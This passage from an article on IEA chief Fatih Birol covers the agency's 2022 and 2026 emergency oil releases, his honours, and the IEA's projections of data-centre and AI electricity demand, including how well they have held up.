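Meanwhile, the agency's original job had become urgent again. After Russia invaded Ukraine, IEA members agreed on 1 March 2022 to release a little over 60 million barrels from their emergency stocks, and a month later they agreed to release another 120 million. In 2026, war in Iran disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of the Gulf's oil. On 11 March, the agency announced a release of 400 million barrels, more than twice the two 2022 releases combined.

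The disruption was also much more severe than in 2022, when the main fear was that sanctions and buyers' reluctance would keep Russian oil off the market, but much of it found new customers in Asia. Oil that cannot leave the Gulf by sea can get out only through a few pipelines. About 20 million barrels a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war, so 400 million barrels would make up for a complete stoppage for only 20 days. They would last longer in a partial stoppage, but selling them would still deplete members' reserves.

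Birol drew a similar conclusion in an October interview with the Chinese news agency Xinhua, published in Global Times' *China's clean energy achievements accelerate global energy transition, says IEA chief* (2026). He said the release had helped calm the market after prices surged, but that such releases could only cushion a disruption, not provide a lasting solution. The claim about calming the market is his own assessment of his agency's action. It is also slightly at odds with the IEA's position that emergency stocks are not a tool for managing prices, although it is hard to relieve a shortage without affecting the price.

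Birol sees a lasting remedy in the ways countries are reducing their need for imported fuel. He told Xinhua that renewable energy and electric cars were growing quickly for reasons of security as well as climate, and that nuclear power had new momentum. Coal use had also risen modestly in response to the crisis. In November he told TIME's Justin Worland that he saw no "credible pathway" back to the energy world before the war (Worland 2026, *The Energy World Will Never Be the Same*).

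An American departure would also weaken the IEA's collective stock releases. The United States contributes the largest share because it consumes more oil than any other member. Other governments could probably cover its dues of $6 million a year, but they would find it much harder to replace its share of a release.

### Honours

Governments on several sides of these disputes have honoured Birol. The main honours since he took charge are below, with the reasons given for each.

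| Date | Honour | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | TIME100, TIME's list of influential people | Advice on cutting emissions and the net zero report |
| January 2022, presented December 2023 | Legion of Honour, France | Work on energy and climate change |
| July 2023 | Foreign member, Chinese Academy of Engineering | Services to energy engineering, economics and climate action |
| May 2024 | Order of Zayed II, United Arab Emirates | Support for the agreements at COP28 |
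| 2024 | Gwanghwa Medal, South Korea | Work on energy security and climate change |
| 2025 | Order of Merit, Italy | Contributions to energy security and policy |
| 2026 | TIME100, for the second time | Keeping countries aligned on energy security |

France named Birol a knight of the Legion of Honour nearly two years before he received the insignia, so the honour has two dates. Daily Sabah's *France honors IEA chief Birol with 'Legion d'Honneur'* (2022) reported the award on 5 January 2022. Macron presented the insignia at the Elysée Palace, according to the IEA's *President Emmanuel Macron of France awards Legion of Honour*, dated 6 December 2023. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Li Xiaohong meets IEA head Fatih Birol* (2023) records that the academy's president gave Birol the certificate for his Chinese honour on 5 July 2023.

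The two TIME tributes reflect the change in the agency's politics. In 2021 John Kerry, then the US climate envoy, praised Birol as an authority on "what it will take to slash carbon emissions". According to the IEA, in 2026 TIME praised him first for keeping the agency "true to its founding mission of energy security and cooperation", and mentioned climate change only after energy for development in poorer countries.

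Birol's official biography also lists decorations from Austria, Belgium, Germany, Japan, Portugal and Sweden, an honorary doctorate from Imperial College London, and honorary life membership of Galatasaray, the Istanbul football club.

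## How did artificial intelligence come onto Birol's agenda?

Artificial intelligence (AI) came onto Birol's agenda because of the electricity it uses. Since 2017 the IEA has published projections for data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. In 2024 the agency began a programme on AI itself, and by early 2025 Birol was addressing heads of state about it.

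### Why data centres concern an energy agency

Servers use about 60 per cent of the electricity in a modern data centre, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Cooling uses about 7 per cent at the most efficient large sites and more than 30 per cent at less efficient sites that businesses run for themselves.

A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts of power, but a large one built for AI can draw more than 100. The IEA's *Artificial intelligence* equates the yearly consumption of a 100-megawatt centre with that of 100,000 households, and estimates that the largest centre under construction could use as much as 2 million households. At that rate, one terawatt-hour (TWh) would supply about 115,000 households for a year.

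The IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean* compares the power demand of a large data centre to that of a steel mill with an electric arc furnace, but steel mills are less likely to stand close together. Data centres use only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, yet in December 2024 the IEA put their share at 20 per cent in Ireland and over 25 per cent in the US state of Virginia. The strain on the grid is worse because a data centre can be running in two to three years, while a new grid connection can take five to ten years in many places.

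### From a side topic to a special report

The IEA's *Digitalisation and Energy* (2017) contained what the agency calls the first projections of their kind for data centres. AI became prominent in its work with the annual electricity report of January 2024. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reproduces the report's main estimate that data centres, cryptocurrencies and AI together used about 460 TWh in 2022. The figure could pass 1,000 TWh by 2026 in the highest projection, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026*. In July the agency said data centres could use 3 per cent of the world's electricity by 2026, but acknowledged that it needed better data (Axios' *Heat, AI help spike global power demand* (2024)).

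The World Energy Outlook of October 2024 was calmer in tone about AI. Birol wrote that the world would add as much electricity demand each year as its ten largest cities use. Breakthrough Energy's *Global electricity demand set to soar, but don’t blame artificial intelligence* reports that the agency did not regard AI as the main reason. The agency expected air conditioning, electric cars and manufacturing all to add more demand than data centres.

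Two months later Birol was giving AI much more prominence. On 4 and 5 December 2024, the IEA hosted about 500 people at its Paris headquarters for a conference on energy and AI, including ministers and senior officials from about 25 countries and executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Birol told them, "There is no AI without energy – specifically electricity." He made this the first of six principles in his closing remarks. The others, according to the IEA's *Chair's Summary of the High-Level Roundtable on Energy & AI*, concerned energy security, shared data, fair access, supportive policies and continued dialogue.

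On 11 February 2025 he repeated this message at the AI Action Summit in Paris, to an audience of around 300 that included Emmanuel Macron, the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi and the US vice president JD Vance. According to the IEA, Birol warned that "many projects could be delayed or even cancelled" unless governments, energy companies and technology companies worked together on power supply. AI was probably a convenient subject for him while the IEA's members were arguing about climate change. The United States has the most data centres, and the European Commission wants to triple the European Union's capacity, so both can use the agency's figures.

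The agency published its first special report on the subject, *Energy and AI*, on 10 April 2025. In June it opened an online observatory that tracks data centres and collects examples of AI in the energy industry. The IEA says it also worked with Canada on an AI and energy plan for the G7 group of rich democracies.

Birol called AI "one of the biggest stories in the energy world today" when he launched the 2025 report. The agency's analysts, however, projected that data centres would account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030. Birol cited countries where the share was much higher: almost half in the United States, more than half in Japan and as much as a fifth in Malaysia. The IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* contains both his remarks and the findings.

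### The projections and the first year's result

The 2025 report put data centres' electricity consumption at 415 TWh in 2024 and projected about 945 TWh in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now. That would be just under 3 per cent of the world's electricity. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported it as 3 per cent of the world's energy, which would be far more because energy includes the fuel burned in vehicles, boilers and furnaces.

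For data centres' electricity consumption to rise from 415 to 945 TWh in six years, it must grow by about 15 per cent a year. In 2025 it grew by 17 per cent, to 485 TWh, and consumption at data centres focused on AI grew by 50 per cent, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up report that the IEA published on 16 April 2026. The 2025 total was roughly 2 per cent above the 476 TWh or so that steady 15 per cent growth would have produced. The projection was therefore close in its first year, though one year is too short to judge a six-year projection.

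The follow-up barely changed the projection for 2030. World Energy Outlook 2026, published that November, gave a slightly higher figure of roughly 1,000 TWh in its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA's list of reports on data centres and AI also includes *Powering Artificial Intelligence*.

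The table compares the yearly growth that each projection requires. For November 2026, the calculation starts from the 2025 consumption estimated in April.

| Projection published | Starting point | End point | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (highest projection) | 460 TWh in 2022 | 1,000 TWh in 2026 | 21% |
| April 2025 | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh in 2030 | 15% |
| April 2026 | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 | 14% |
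| November 2026 | 485 TWh in 2025 | About 1,000 TWh in 2030 | 16% |

If data centres' electricity consumption kept growing at the 2025 rate, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030. The April 2026 projection is lower because it assumes that growth will slow, and slow sharply at AI-focused centres. Consumption at those centres is projected to triple to around 465 TWh by 2030, growing by about 25 per cent a year, half the 2025 rate.

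Spencer and colleagues explain why they did not raise their projection although investment was booming. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to spend 75 per cent more in 2026. But the IEA's model counts servers, using the computer industry's projections of how many it will make and ship over the next five years, and higher spending cannot immediately increase that number. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which will probably remain scarce until at least late 2027. Analysts estimate that until then memory makers can supply enough for about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year, roughly what the projection already assumes. Buyers of gas turbines may also have to wait around five years.

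For similar reasons, lists of planned data centres are a poor guide to demand. In Texas, large customers, mostly data centres, had asked the grid operator for 63 gigawatts of connections by December 2024 and more than 230 by January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts, and developers will not build all of these projects.

This argument is good for the next two years but weaker for the end of the decade. If the memory shortage ends in late 2027, manufacturers will have two years to speed up before 2030, although waits for turbines and grid connections may last longer. The team itself expects the limits to loosen after 2030, and thinks demand could then exceed its central projection.

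The 2025 report's central projection is that data centres will use about 1,200 TWh in 2035. In its alternative cases, they would use about 700 TWh if AI spread slowly and construction was delayed, 970 TWh if efficiency improved quickly, and more than 1,700 TWh if AI spread faster and suppliers kept up. Efficiency is especially hard to predict. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but newer uses, such as making videos or running AI agents on long tasks, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

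A web search found no detailed outside criticism of the 2025 and 2026 projections. Several likely critics had commented on drafts of the second report. The reviewers listed in Spencer and colleagues include specialists from Koomey Analytics and the AI company Hugging Face, as well as employees of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Their comments are not public, and they did not necessarily agree with the result.

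The agency's own earlier figures give better grounds for doubt. Consumption would have had to double between 2025 and 2026 to reach the 1,000 TWh the agency mentioned in January 2024. That projection included cryptocurrencies, so the comparison is not exact. But the October 2024 estimate of data centre use without them, 240 to 340 TWh in 2022 according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2024*, was only 120 to 220 TWh lower than the earlier estimate, which is too little to explain the gap. The agency also changed its date for when data centres might use 3 per cent of the world's electricity, from 2026 to 2030.

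Even present consumption is uncertain. In January 2024, the IEA estimated that American data centres had used 200 TWh in 2022, according to S&P Global (2024). The 2025 report projected that their consumption would rise by 240 TWh, or 130 per cent, between 2024 and 2030, which implies that they used only about 185 TWh in 2024. Consumption had almost certainly risen since 2022, so the agency must have lowered its estimate or changed what it counted. Its early errors on data centres were therefore overestimates, unlike its errors on solar power.

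### Birol's argument about electricity

Birol argues that a shortage of power could hold AI back, and the behaviour of American data centre developers supports this claim. Many plan to generate their own power from gas because they cannot get a grid connection soon enough. To make this supply reliable, they must build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre needs. But only about a fifth of these projects have reached land clearing or construction, and developers also face other obstacles. In the second quarter of 2025, local concerns about the environment, electricity bills and other effects blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion.

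When the second report came out, Birol said countries offering "secure, affordable and rapid access to electricity will be one step ahead", according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Speed probably matters more to developers than price. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including its computers. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt for a year costs about $880, or roughly 2 per cent of that investment. A developer loses more by leaving the computers idle than by paying somewhat more for electricity. Fast connections will not be enough on their own, because every country also needs chips, which are scarce.

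Affordability matters more to other customers. Spencer and colleagues found that data centres do not necessarily raise electricity prices. Where a system has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower prices by spreading the cost of power stations and grids over more sales. Where supply is tight, the system may need new power stations and lines, and prices can rise if regulators do not make data centres pay their share.

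Birol also said that the IEA "was early in recognising" AI's dependence on energy. The claim is fair for data centres, which the IEA was studying in 2017, but its dedicated work on AI began in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release set off the AI boom.

### Can AI help the energy system?

Birol has argued since the 2024 conference that AI can also speed up energy innovation and make the energy system more efficient and secure. Grid operators already use it to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants, and to find faults before they cause power cuts. The IEA estimates that wide use of current AI applications in the electricity industry could save up to $110 billion a year and free 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing transmission lines.

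The possible savings across the economy are even larger. According to the 2026 report, well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final consumption. That equals about 3,600 TWh, roughly three times what data centres would use that year in the central projection, although much of the saving would be in fuel rather than electricity. Some of it could also be lost if, for example, self-driving cars drew passengers away from public transport.

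These savings depend on energy companies adopting the technology, which they are doing slowly. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes the energy sector as struggling to keep pace with the growth of data centres. In an IEA survey, energy companies' biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. They also lack data, because open electricity data policies cover only 10 per cent of world consumption. Participants at Birol's 2024 conference had already named skills and data as barriers. His claim is sound as a description of AI's potential, but the agency's evidence does not yet show savings on that scale.

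In 2026 Birol went further and said that AI, while still an "energy taker", was "becoming an energy maker". Spencer and colleagues applied the same phrase, more accurately, to the technology industry. Technology companies signed about 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. Their conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts in a year. These contracts can help developers finance new power stations, but the first small reactors will not run until around 2030, and the data centres will use much of the power themselves.

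### Other risks from AI

In his IEA speeches and statements on AI between December 2024 and April 2026, Birol hardly discussed risks outside energy, and he did not discuss whether people might lose control of advanced AI or use it to cause serious harm. He called for protection against cyberattacks and warned against widening existing gaps in access to digital technology and energy, but both points concerned the use of AI in the energy industry. His broadest remark came at the launch of the 2025 report, when he called AI "a tool, potentially an incredibly powerful one" and said that societies, governments and companies would decide how to use it.
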